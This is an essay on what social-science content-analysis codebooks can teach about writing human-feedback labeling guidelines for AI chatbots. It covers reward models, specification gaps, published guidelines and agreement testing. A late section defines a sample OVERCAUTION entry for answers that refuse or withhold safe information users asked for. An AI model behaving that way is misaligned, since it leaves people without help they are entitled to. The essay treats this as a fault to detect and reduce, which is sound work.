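# What content-analysis codebooks teach about writing guidelines for human feedback

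## How researchers code text and how people label AI answers

Content analysis is the systematic sorting of text or other material into defined categories so that researchers can count and compare what they find. Social scientists use it on newspapers, speeches, interviews and children's drawings. The people who do the sorting, called coders, work from a codebook, a written document that contains a definition of each category and rules for when it applies and when it does not.

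Developers of AI chatbots do something that looks similar. To train a chatbot, they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the chatbot toward the kind of answer people choose. The labelers who make these choices may also have written instructions, known as labeling guidelines. Social scientists have long experience of writing rules that different people apply in the same way. Developers could plausibly use some of what they have learned, though how much depends on how similar the two jobs are.

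### A small content analysis

A content analysis starts with a question. In *Coding Verbal Data*, Krippendorff says this entitles analysts to ignore most of what a text means to its ordinary readers and keep only the meanings that bear on the question.

Watson, Benning and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptions of Scientific Evidence and Uncertainty of Unproven COVID-19 Therapies*, examined how US news portrayed the evidence and uncertainty about three unproven treatments: hydroxychloroquine, remdesivir and convalescent plasma (plasma from people who have recovered). They searched a database for reports from January to July 2020 and found 1,136. They removed duplicates and unusable items, drew 550 at random, and dropped those that barely discussed a treatment, which left 449. They coded each report's discussion of each treatment separately, so a report on two treatments counted twice, and the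 449 reports yielded 479 discussions.

For each discussion, the coders recorded the main theme, such as politics or safety and efficacy, whether the discussion mentioned scientific evidence, and whether it mentioned any limitation of that evidence. They also recorded who made claims about the treatment: a prominent person, an institution, an expert or the government. The codebook defined each of these. "Limitations of evidence", for instance, meant aspects of a study that the report presented as shortcomings, such as small samples and nonrandomized designs.

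The team drafted the codebook from earlier research and adjusted it while reading nine articles. Two coders then independently coded the same 50 reports. They agreed well on themes and evidence, but little better than chance on who was making the claims. Their median kappa for claim-makers was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The draft had no clear category for a scientist speaking on behalf of a government agency, who could count as either an expert or government. The team decided to count such speakers as government, clarified other definitions, and had the same coders code 20 new articles. The median rose to 0.73. Each coder then took about half the reports, and the two reviewed the hard ones and a random tenth together.

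Most studies follow some version of the routine described in *SCALE* (2025), a project that uses AI agents to imitate content analysts. Human analysts independently code 10 to 20 texts, meet to discuss their discrepancies and revise the codebook. They repeat this cycle three to five times before anyone codes the full collection.

What comes out at the end is a table. These are some of the results that Watson and colleagues reported:

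| Share of discussions that | Hydroxychloroquine (299) | Remdesivir (122) | Convalescent plasma (58) | All (479) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention scientific evidence | 78% | 63% | 21% | 67% |
| mention limitations of the evidence | 35% | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| portray the treatment as effective | 14% | 75% | 66% | 35% |
| have a prominent person making claims | 79% | 7% | 2% | 51% |
| have an expert making claims | 49% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
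| have the government making claims | 60% | 35% | 21% | 49% |

Two thirds of the discussions mentioned evidence, and about a quarter mentioned a limitation of it. Donald Trump made nearly all the prominent-person claims about hydroxychloroquine. The team's ruling on government scientists affects the last two rows. If the team had ruled the other way, experts would have had a larger share and the government a smaller one, based on the same news reports.

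### One preference label, from click to chatbot

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) had labelers chat with a model about any task they liked. At each turn, the labeler saw two possible answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Each pick produced a preference label, which is a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

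A preference label holds very little information. The labelers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other work that also reduced graded preferences to a two-way signal. The chosen answer can also be wrong, because when both answers are wrong, the label marks the less wrong one.

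Suppose a user writes that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. Answer A advises them to see a doctor, while answer B tells them they are surely healthy and should get some sleep. A labeler picks A.

Developers use a large collection of such labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

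P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here x is A's score minus B's, and the result is the probability that A wins. Equal scores give each an even chance, a one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead gives A a 95 percent chance. Adding ten to every score would change nothing because only the difference matters. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons rather than a measure of anything absolute.

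Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. If A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses their order.

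In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them, without a labeler looking at them. Training then shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method does not resolve whose preferences count when many people's labels are combined.

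Developers now get many of their preference labels from model raters, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers kept human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they had a language model compare the answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models is a behavior specification, a developer's document stating how its model should act. The company uses it in training, including to rank responses, Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the current mix of human and model labels, but Lambert thinks those companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

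### When the rules leave a case open

The government scientist in the COVID-19 study exposed a specification gap, which is a case that the written rules leave undecided or decide in two conflicting ways. The tired user's prompt exposes one in preference labeling. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses that prompt to show how three reasonable principles conflict. An answer should be accurate, refer people to experts, and avoid making an anxious patient more anxious. If the guidelines list all three without ranking them, two labelers can follow them and still choose different answers. A labeler who puts referral first will pick A, while one who cares most about calming the user may well pick B.

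Labelers still have to give an answer when the instructions don't settle a comparison. In the setup that Bai and colleagues used, they could not record a tie or report that the instructions didn't cover the case. Labelers therefore use their own judgment. For this reason, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats every preference label as a small act of interpretation. It extends the point to model raters, which also have to put one principle first when given three unranked ones.

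If 100 labelers compare the two answers, and 70 pick the referral and 30 the reassurance, the reward model's best-fitting scores put the referral ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. This difference averages over two readings of the guidelines, but someone looking only at the scores couldn't tell that labelers had read the guidelines in two ways.

Training then pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores higher, limited only by a penalty for straying from its original behavior, so it does not simply recommend a doctor 70 percent of the time. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the chatbot began by giving both answers equally often, the mathematical optimum favors the referral by nearly five thousand to one. Real training stops short of that optimum but moves toward it. If only 45 of a different hundred labelers had preferred the referral, training would have moved the chatbot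 toward reassurance instead. In both cases, no one at the company decided how the chatbot should treat tired people.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model "hidden context", which includes a labeler's private reading of an unclear rule. They showed that, with unlimited data and randomly paired answers, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

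This kind of vote measures how many people prefer each answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather see other information than details about Pell Grants, the US aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the money lose a great deal.

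Sometimes a developer notices the conflict and writes a rule for it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project handled user requests for something potentially harmful. The project told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even so, the training labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Gaps in the instructions may not explain all of the disagreement, since labelers also misread, get tired and have different tastes.

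### Where the two jobs differ

Coders usually record what a text contains. A coder who says that a report mentions a limitation of the evidence can point to the sentence. Some codes take more judgment (Watson and colleagues had their coders choose the theme that best fit a whole report), but they are still claims about the text. Preference labelers judge which answer is better, and developers use these judgments largely where they have no correct answer to check against. RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, gives the example "Which poem is better?" Where answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically from a right answer and a wrong one.

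A code's name also states what is being judged, so when two coders disagree about "limitations of evidence", the team knows which definition to reread. But if two labelers disagree about whether answer A or answer B is better, they may differ over accuracy, tone, length or something that neither could name. Buyl and colleagues make the related complaint that a choice alone doesn't show which principle decided it.

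The two groups also want different things from their labels. Researchers mostly want proportions, which can be accurate despite a fair number of mistakes. If one coder wrongly credits ten reports with a limitation and the other overlooks ten real ones, the 26 percent figure doesn't change. Developers want a training signal that generalizes to prompts and answers labelers haven't seen, so the same twenty mistakes are harmless only if they follow no pattern. If the ten false credits all went to reports with a cautious tone, a reward model could learn to give that tone higher scores.

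The texts in a content analysis normally existed before the research began, and they don't change while the team revises its codebook. In preference labeling, the model being trained writes the texts. According to Lambert, labels work best on answers from the model's current version or a closely related one, so developers keep collecting new labels. In one phase, Bai and colleagues gave their labelers updated models roughly every week for five weeks. Guidelines that covered the answers in the first week may not cover those in the fifth.

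Coding teams are usually small, and their members discuss how to interpret the text. Beresford, Wutich and colleagues found in *Coding Qualitative Data at Scale* (2022) that most teams in the methods literature have two to four coders, though their own laboratory has run projects with as many as 54. In *Herbal remedy clinical trials in the media* (Bubela, Boon and Caulfield, 2008), two students coded newspaper stories. They worked together under supervision for two weeks, kept a log of every interpretation they agreed on, and met occasionally after they began coding separately.

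AI projects use more labelers than content-analysis studies use coders, though a few labelers can supply much of the data. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, used 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half the data. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the labels that Bai and colleagues had gathered when they first reviewed their workforce. Labelers and coders differ more in how much they confer. Bai and colleagues largely left labelers to define helpfulness and harmfulness by intuition, hoping that varied judgments would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors worked more like a coding team, with detailed written instructions and a shared chat room for questions.

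Both projects are several years old. Developers today often buy labels through specialist vendors, and the developer and vendor agree on long instruction documents that cover many corner cases. It is difficult to find out whether the vendors' labelers ever discuss hard cases with one another. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

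## What a written labeling rule has to contain

Research teams at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) often have two or more people code the same material, sometimes at sites far apart. These coders can't settle every doubt by asking a colleague, so they need the answers in the codebook. In 1998, MacQueen, McLellan-Lemal and Kay published the six-part format their CDC teams used for codebook entries. Their sample entry is for the code MARGIN, which marks passages where someone talks about marginalized members of a community.

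| Part | What the MARGIN entry contains | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Code | MARGIN | Coders name the category in different ways, and passages go missing from the count |
| Brief definition | Marginalized community members | A coder scanning a long list picks the wrong code |
| Full definition | Groups that others view negatively, treat as outsiders and keep from taking part in the community | Each coder applies a private idea of "marginalized" |
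| When to use | All references to such groups, including words like "outcasts", "radicals" and "strangers" | Coders miss passages that never use the word "marginalized" |
| When not to use | Groups in institutions for health or criminal reasons (use INSTIT); groups that chose to live at the edge (use SELFMAR) | Coders give the same kind of passage different codes |
| Example | An interview remark about "outcast" drug dealers, junkies and prostitutes | Coders read the definition too narrowly or too broadly |

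A coder with only the brief definition would probably find most of the obvious passages. The other parts help with the less obvious ones. The full definition makes clear that other people set a marginalized group apart, and the exclusions assign self-chosen outsiders to a different code. Because of the exclusions, a coder might file drug dealers under INSTIT for breaking the law, but the example shows that MARGIN covers those still living in the community.

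### Rules for the whole set

Good entries can still make a bad codebook if they don't fit together. Coders first need to know what unit to label. If one coder labels sentences and another labels whole articles, they will get different counts from the same definitions. In the COVID-19 study, the unit was one report's discussion of one treatment.

In preference labeling, the unit being labeled becomes unclear when the conversation is long. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected. Its labelers judge only the last answer in a conversation, but they take everything before it into account.

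Categories also shouldn't overlap, unless coders may apply several at once. Watson and colleagues let coders record several kinds of claim-maker for the same discussion but only one main theme. NVIDIA's guidelines contain a small overlap. Labelers first rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then record how much better the winner is. A difference of 0 to 1 points goes with "slightly better", 1 to 2 with "better", and 2 or more with "much better", so a difference of exactly 1 or 2 points fits two categories. The guidelines also describe each level, which helps, but labelers could still interpret "clearly better but not by a very large margin" quite differently.

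Labelers from one of NVIDIA's two vendors mostly chose "better", while those from the other more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier. The overlapping ranges may have contributed, but this is hard to know because the two groups worked on different material.

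Finally, a codebook needs a fallback category, such as "other", for items that fit none of the rest, and it should describe what belongs there. If "other" means only "none of the above", it will collect odd items along with any that a tired coder couldn't place. In NVIDIA's guidelines, the fallback is the option "neither response is valid". Labelers may use it only if both answers score 1 or 2 for helpfulness, and the guidelines reserve it for egregious failures.

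*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a very large preference dataset, discarded a pair of answers if the labeler couldn't decide between them. This keeps noise out of the training data. But a labeler may be undecided because the answers are equally good, the subject is too difficult, or the guidelines don't cover the case, and only the last of these is a reason to rewrite the guidelines.

### Deciding what the construct means

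Someone has to decide what a construct means before anyone can word a rule for it. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels that lead from an idea to data. The first is the background concept, which is all the meanings people attach to a word like "democracy". The second is the systematized concept, the specific version that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. Researchers can also change an indicator or even the concept after seeing the scores.

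Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid if its scores capture the systematized concept, and they treat arguments about the background concept as a separate matter. Suppose someone complains that a chatbot's helpfulness labels ignore emotional support. If the developer defined helpfulness as completing the user's task, the labels may be valid and the complaint is about the definition, so retraining the labelers wouldn't fix it.

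They also warn against three traps. The first is defining a concept however one likes, because colleagues will misunderstand or dismiss a definition that strays too far from ordinary use. The second is insisting that a word can have only one definition, as some do in the dispute over whether democracy is a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree. The third is stopping at a one-sentence definition without working out what it implies. This last trap seems the most relevant to AI developers, who often give labelers a single sentence on helpfulness.

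OpenAI's InstructGPT team made a deliberate choice of this kind in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) recounts that the team wanted an honest model but couldn't observe what a model believes. The team instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. Truthfulness is a narrower construct than honesty, but labelers can check it.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) examines what happens when researchers skip this step. It distinguishes two kinds of error. Conceptualization errors come from an incomplete definition, while operationalization errors occur when coders or models misapply a definition. The paper's running example is "protest", which four established codebooks define in four ways. ACE comes from a program for extracting information from text, ACLED and CAMEO are systems for recording political events, and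 the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) tracks protests in the United States.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Separate subclass | Included |
| Online protests | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |
| Labor strikes | Included | Excluded unless people also demonstrate | Separate subclass | Not coded |

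If a news report says that angry young people smashed shop windows, the event could count as a protest under one codebook and not under another. Halterman and Keith don't think any of the four codebooks is more accurate than the others, since each suits a different purpose. A researcher who thinks that peaceful protests encourage others to speak out needs a definition that excludes violence, so neither the word "protest" alone nor a dictionary definition is enough.

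Human coders tend to get an unclear definition clarified, because they ask whether strikes count or how many people are needed. A language model will usually return a plausible label without asking, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure. One of their examples is their own 2021 study of communal violence in India, in which they and two colleagues had a model judge whether police had failed to intervene but did not define "intervene".

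To show the damage, they simulated 10,000 documents. In the simulation, a peaceful protest raises some outcome, such as the vote against the government, by 1 point, and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events, but the incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so coders using it count violent events as protests. A simulated model labels all the documents, making some random errors, and perfect human coders label 1,000 of the documents. A standard statistical method then uses the human labels to correct for the model's errors.

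The method recovered the true effect with the complete codebook, but with the incomplete one its estimate was wrong in all conditions, even as the model's own errors approached zero. In the simulation, violent events make up about 25.7 percent of what the incomplete codebook counts as protests, so the expected estimate is about 0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5), or −0.54, and a researcher would conclude that protests backfire. The correction can't help because the human coders worked from the same incomplete definition.

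The size of this error depends on settings that one of the two chose, and a gap unrelated to the outcome would have done much less harm. Halterman and Keith also limit their argument to tasks where a complete codebook would give every document one correct label. That includes "does this answer contain a wrong dose?" but not "which poem is better?" The lesson seems to carry over to questions like the one about the dose. Developers who check a model rater against human labels will find the model's mistakes, but not a gap in the guidelines that the model and the humans share.

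### What published labeling guidelines contain

Most developers publish too little for outsiders to judge how well they have done any of this. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All five companies aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They rarely state what should happen when these conflict, and their newer reports disclose less about labeling than their early ones.

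Lambert says the InstructGPT instructions are still a popular example. Labelers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, marked specific problems, and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The problems included failing to follow the instruction, giving harmful advice and denigrating a protected class. These problem labels work much like codes, since each names one thing to look for in one answer.

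Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in the same year and mostly let their labelers judge helpfulness and harmlessness by intuition. The labelers got short explanations and a few good and bad examples, which correspond to the first and last parts of an entry in MacQueen's terms, but little of what goes in between. But the researchers collected the two kinds of label separately. For harmlessness, labelers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful of its two answers.

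Meta also separated the two for Llama 2 in 2023, partly to give labelers more specific guidelines for each. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 has a short paragraph on each of six criteria, including conciseness and "debiasing", but Chalkidis found no order of priority among them.

More recent guidelines differ considerably in how much they decide for the labeler. The Skywork project varied its rules by task and by how objective and controversial the question was. *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from the data vendor Mercor, gives helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness a sentence each and ranks them in that order. Taken literally, this ranking means labelers should prefer the more helpful answer even if it is harmful. Labelers have to explain such trade-offs in writing.

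*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes the guidelines that 16 labelers used to compare long research reports. The guidelines are unusually strict about procedure. Labelers list what the query asks for, read both reports in full without comparing them, reread them side by side to compare them on four dimensions, and only then choose.

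| Guidelines | Qualities | If the qualities conflict | If neither answer stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Three, with specific signs of harm | Helpfulness first for training, truthfulness and harmlessness first for evaluation | Labelers may record a tie |
| Anthropic (2022) | Two, mostly open to interpretation | No published rule, but separate labels | No ties; researchers drop the weakest preferences |
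| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Helpfulness and safety, with guidelines for each | Separate labels | "Negligibly better/unsure" |
| NVIDIA (2025) | Five, with a description of every score | A ranked list | The shorter answer wins a tie |
| Research reports (2026) | Four | Labelers decide | Forced choice; low-confidence pairs go back for relabeling |

NVIDIA's guidelines come closest to a codebook. Like MARGIN, they have exclusions that send a problem to the right category. For example, labelers should count the lack of a table the user asked for against correctness, not clarity, and irrelevant padding against clarity, not length.

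### One question, several constructs

A class exercise for Brandeis University students in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) shows why "which is better?" is hard to answer consistently. The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. One answer is thorough and rather formal, while the other is shorter and uses the example of spending $15 on lunch. Each group writes its own three to five criteria, then its members rate the answers separately and compare results. A group that values completeness will lean toward the first answer and one that cares about the audience will lean toward the second, so groups can disagree without anyone misreading anything.

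Paid labelers also mix several qualities in their judgments. Wang and colleagues searched their labelers' written reasons for keywords and found that 49 percent mentioned correctness, 50 percent clarity, and 31 percent length or detail. The last figure seems to conflict with the guidelines, which say that length should usually have no direct effect on the choice, but it may overstate the role of length because a labeler who calls an answer "detailed" may mean that it is complete.

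One alternative is to have labelers rate each quality separately and then use a stated rule to pick the winner. Suppose labelers give answer A 5 points for correctness and 3 for clarity, and give answer B 4 and 5. If correctness always comes first, A wins. If the two scores are added, B wins 9 to 8. With a weight of *w* on correctness and 1 − *w* on clarity, A wins whenever *w* is greater than two thirds. The ratings stay the same under each rule, so a developer who changes the trade-off can recalculate the winners without paying anyone to read the answers again.

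A strict order of priority is weak because a trivial advantage in correctness beats any advantage in clarity. NVIDIA's guidelines soften this by having labelers weigh the effect of errors instead of counting them. If the question is who won the 2024 European soccer championship, an answer with the right team but the wrong date and city beats one with only the team wrong. But the first item in NVIDIA's order is overall helpfulness, which covers all the other qualities. Labelers therefore still do much of the weighing in their heads, although the separate ratings record what they had to weigh.

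Instructions for model raters can have the same problem. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4 with a description of each band, which is more than many human labelers get. The scale combines relevance, completeness, clarity and several other qualities in one score. It puts harmful suggestions in the lowest band and clear, actionable guidance in the second highest, so a clear, actionable answer with a harmful suggestion fits both.

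Developers may have reason to leave the trade-off to labelers. The guidelines for research reports deliberately set no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people balance the four dimensions for different queries. That seems reasonable if the developer wants to learn people's own trade-offs, but less so if the developer already has a view and just hasn't written it down. The report labelers also write down the main reason for each choice, which preserves some information that a click alone would lose.

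Separate ratings also take much more work. NVIDIA's labelers rate five qualities per answer and write at least 50 words to justify each helpfulness score. Developers may then make little use of the results. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data, and Chalkidis found no mention of InstructGPT's problem labels playing any special role in training its reward model. Separate ratings could still help a team work out why two labelers disagreed.

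### A complete entry for "avoid unnecessary caution"

"Avoid unnecessary caution" is not much of a rule, because it doesn't say which caution is unnecessary. NVIDIA's guidelines have a checkbox for "unwarranted refusal" but don't define it, and labelers skip any prompt that asks for medical advice, where it matters a great deal whether a refusal is warranted.

The first step is to decide what the construct means. "Caution" could refer to refusing, sending the user to a doctor, adding disclaimers or lecturing. "Unnecessary" could mean unnecessary for this user, for most users or for the developer's legal protection. The entry below defines caution as unnecessary when it keeps users from getting information they asked for and nothing in the conversation justifies that. A developer who also wanted to count excessive disclaimers would need a different entry.

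Suppose an adult asks how much acetaminophen (also known as paracetamol), a common painkiller, they can take in a day.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | OVERCAUTION |
| Brief definition | Withholds safe information that the user asked for |
| Full definition | The answer leaves out information that (1) the user asked for and (2) ordinary public guidance, such as a package leaflet, contains, although (3) nothing in the conversation suggests an unusual risk to this user or anyone else |
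| When to use | Refusals, referrals that replace the information, and answers too vague to act on, if all three conditions hold |
| When not to use | The user mentions something that changes the risk, such as an illness or having already taken too much. For long disclaimers around a full answer, use WORDY. For a wrong figure, use INCORRECT. For a missing warning that this user needs, use NO WARNING |
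| Clear case | The answer says that it can't give medical advice and suggests asking a doctor |
| Clear non-case | The answer gives the daily limit and the minimum time between doses from the package, and adds that many cold remedies contain the same drug |
| Borderline pair 1 | Answer A is the clear non-case above. Answer B contains the same information after four sentences about not being a doctor. Neither is OVERCAUTION. B is WORDY, so A wins |
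| Borderline pair 2 | The user adds that they have several alcoholic drinks every night. Answer A gives the package limit and doesn't mention alcohol. Answer B explains that heavy drinking raises the risk of liver damage from this drug, gives no figure and tells the user to ask a pharmacist before taking any. B is not OVERCAUTION. A is NO WARNING, so B wins |

The entry also needs rules for the set of codes it belongs to. The unit is one whole answer, read with the conversation before it. Labelers check both answers for each code before they choose a winner. When the answers have different faults, INCORRECT is the worst, followed by NO WARNING, OVERCAUTION and WORDY. The fallback category is CANNOT JUDGE, which labelers may use only if the prompt doesn't identify the medicine or they can't find official guidance on it.

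The short instruction would do the most harm in the second pair. Answer A is direct and answer B withholds the number, so a labeler who had read only "avoid unnecessary caution" could easily choose A. If many did, the reward model could learn to favor answers that state the standard limit whatever users reveal about themselves. Without the nightly drinking, though, condition 3 would hold, and answer B would be OVERCAUTION.

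Even this entry has a specification gap. An answer might, to be safe, give a limit well below the one on the package and present it as the official maximum. The figure is wrong, so the answer is INCORRECT, and under the order of priority it ranks below a flat refusal. A developer who wants less caution surely didn't intend that. One fix is to reserve INCORRECT for errors that could lead someone to take too much and to count understated limits as OVERCAUTION.

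## How coding teams test and revise a codebook

A careful reader can find some specification gaps by thinking through the rules, as with the understated dose limit in the OVERCAUTION entry. Others turn up only when several people apply the rules to real material and get different answers. Content analysts therefore treat their first codebook as a draft and test it before they code the data they will analyze.

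### The revision cycle

Details vary between teams, but the usual procedure looks like this:

1. Draft the codebook from the research question and a sample of the material.
2. Practice on some items together and talk through anything unclear.
3. Draw a fresh random sample and have each coder code it alone.
4. Compute agreement for every code separately.
5. Discuss the codes that fell short, and look for the wording that led coders in different directions.
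6. Change the codebook.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the codes reach a threshold that the team set in advance.
8. Code the full collection, with some items going to more than one coder as a check.

The team needs to measure agreement separately for each code because an average can hide a code that coders apply inconsistently. In the COVID-19 study, coders agreed well on themes, but their agreement on claim-makers was close to chance. Rare codes also need bigger samples. If a code applies to 4 percent of items, a random sample of 50 will contain about two cases, which is too few to judge agreement.

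Coders work alone in step 3 because the agreement figure is supposed to reflect the codebook. If two coders talk as they go, the more confident one may settle the hard cases for both, and agreement will be high even if the rules are vague. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) sort ways of raising agreement from acceptable to fraudulent. They group sharing codes during a supposedly independent test with making up data.

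Each round needs new items because coders remember how the team settled the old ones. The team also wrote its new rules with the old items in mind, so the rules will probably fit those items better than others. Conry-Murray and colleagues advise teams to record which items they practiced on and keep them out of the test. They also suggest deciding beforehand when practice ends, for example on a fixed date or once all the coders have agreed on more than 90 percent of items twice in a row. Otherwise a team could decide after an unusually good practice session to count it as the test.

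Step 8 includes checks because coders' judgments can drift apart over a long project. Measuring agreement partway through doesn't seem to distort the result. In one of Conry-Murray and colleagues' simulations, average kappa stayed between 0.530 and 0.534 whether they stopped after 50 cases or 300.

### How much revision helps

*Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* (Hruschka, Schwartz and colleagues, 2004) describes the cycle of testing and revising a codebook in three HIV-related interview studies conducted with the CDC. The coders' first attempts differed greatly. By repeatedly revising the codebook and recoding, the teams could reach strong agreement on most codes.

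A before-and-after record like this can't separate the effect of better wording from that of practice, or of coders getting used to one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, come somewhat closer to isolating the wording. The three, all PhD students trained in political science, coded 100 texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics, using a codebook pieced together from a published article. Their alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two coders, was about 0.27. They then wrote a version with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. When they recoded the texts with it, alpha rose to 0.64.

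This test is also confounded, because the students helped write the rules they applied and had already seen all 100 texts. But most of the recent language models in the study agreed with the students more often under the revised version, although two small, older models did worse. The models had no memory of an earlier round, so at least some of the gain seems to have come from the revised wording.

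### Passing a test by luck

A team that repeats the cycle until agreement is high enough gets several chances to pass. Each kappa is an estimate from a limited sample, so some will be high by chance, and a team that reports only its last and best figure will look more reliable than it is.

Conry-Murray and colleagues call this kind of practice kappa-hacking. They simulated a closely related one, in which a team tests several coders and reports only the pair that agrees best. Their four simulated coders had a mediocre average kappa of 0.64 as a group, but the best pair reached 0.70, a common threshold, in more than 30 percent of 5,000 runs. With six coders, the best pair reached that threshold in 52 percent of runs.

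Comparing each coder with an expert reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In another simulation, four coders each matched the expert about 70 percent of the time, and their group kappa was 0.57. There was about a 26 percent chance that at least one would score above 0.70 against the expert.

They didn't simulate repeated rounds separately, but the same logic applies, and a simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Say that two coders would agree on 82 percent of all items if they coded everything, and that there are two equally common categories. Their true kappa is then 0.64. To reach 0.70, they need to agree on 85 percent of the items in a test. If they don't improve at all between tests, their chances are roughly these:

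| Items in each test | Chance of passing a single test | Chance of passing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 50 | 30% | 66% |
| 200 | 16% | 40% |

A team is much more likely to pass a small test by luck than a large one, and close to certain to pass at least one of three small tests. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend reporting the result of every test, including failures, and not changing the passing threshold after seeing the results. A team could also treat all its early rounds as practice and then run one large final test.

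In the COVID-19 study, which reported both its rounds, the rise in kappa for claim-makers is much too large to be due to chance. But the second round had only 20 articles, so the final kappa is a rough estimate.

Some revisions also raise agreement without making anyone a better coder. In the simulations, merging two of three categories raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.71. A merger can be reasonable if the two categories mean nearly the same thing, but then the researchers should also use the merged category in their results. Adding a category for missing data, which any coder can recognize, had a larger effect. When a quarter of the items belonged to this category, kappa for two mediocre coders rose from 0.37 to 0.55. The equivalent in preference labeling would be a test set with many pairs in which one answer is blank or gibberish.

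### Agreement that never reaches the page

Suppose a coder asks at a meeting whether a certain kind of statement counts, and the project leader says yes. Everyone at the meeting remembers the ruling, so agreement goes up in the next round. But if nobody adds the ruling to the codebook, only the people who were there know it.

This may have happened in Tom Hunter's 2025 study of how politicians talk about European Council summits. Hunter's codebook sorts statements about a summit's outcome by whether they claim credit, share credit, shift blame or simply describe the outcome. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) reports that the study reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement. When independent coders applied the released codebook, alpha was only about 0.43.

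Tai and Li think some boundaries between the categories may depend on training, discussion or conventions that a reader can't fully recover from the released text. In their audit, they found that the codebook contained conflicting guidance on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. A trained team could have settled that conflict in conversation, but an outsider with only the text would have had to guess.

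The missing conventions may not explain the entire gap, since the outsiders could also have been less experienced or coded a harder set of statements. But 0.43 may overstate how well the document works on its own. The figure comes from work by Yang and colleagues, and Nakamura and colleagues mention a study by Yang and colleagues in which the coders first reconciled their differences on 20 texts. If these are the same coders, the outsiders also had some discussion to guide them.

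A team can check for this problem by giving the codebook, and nothing else, to people who took no part in writing it, and measuring how well they agree on new items. The original coders should code the same items, because otherwise low agreement among the newcomers might only mean that the items were hard.

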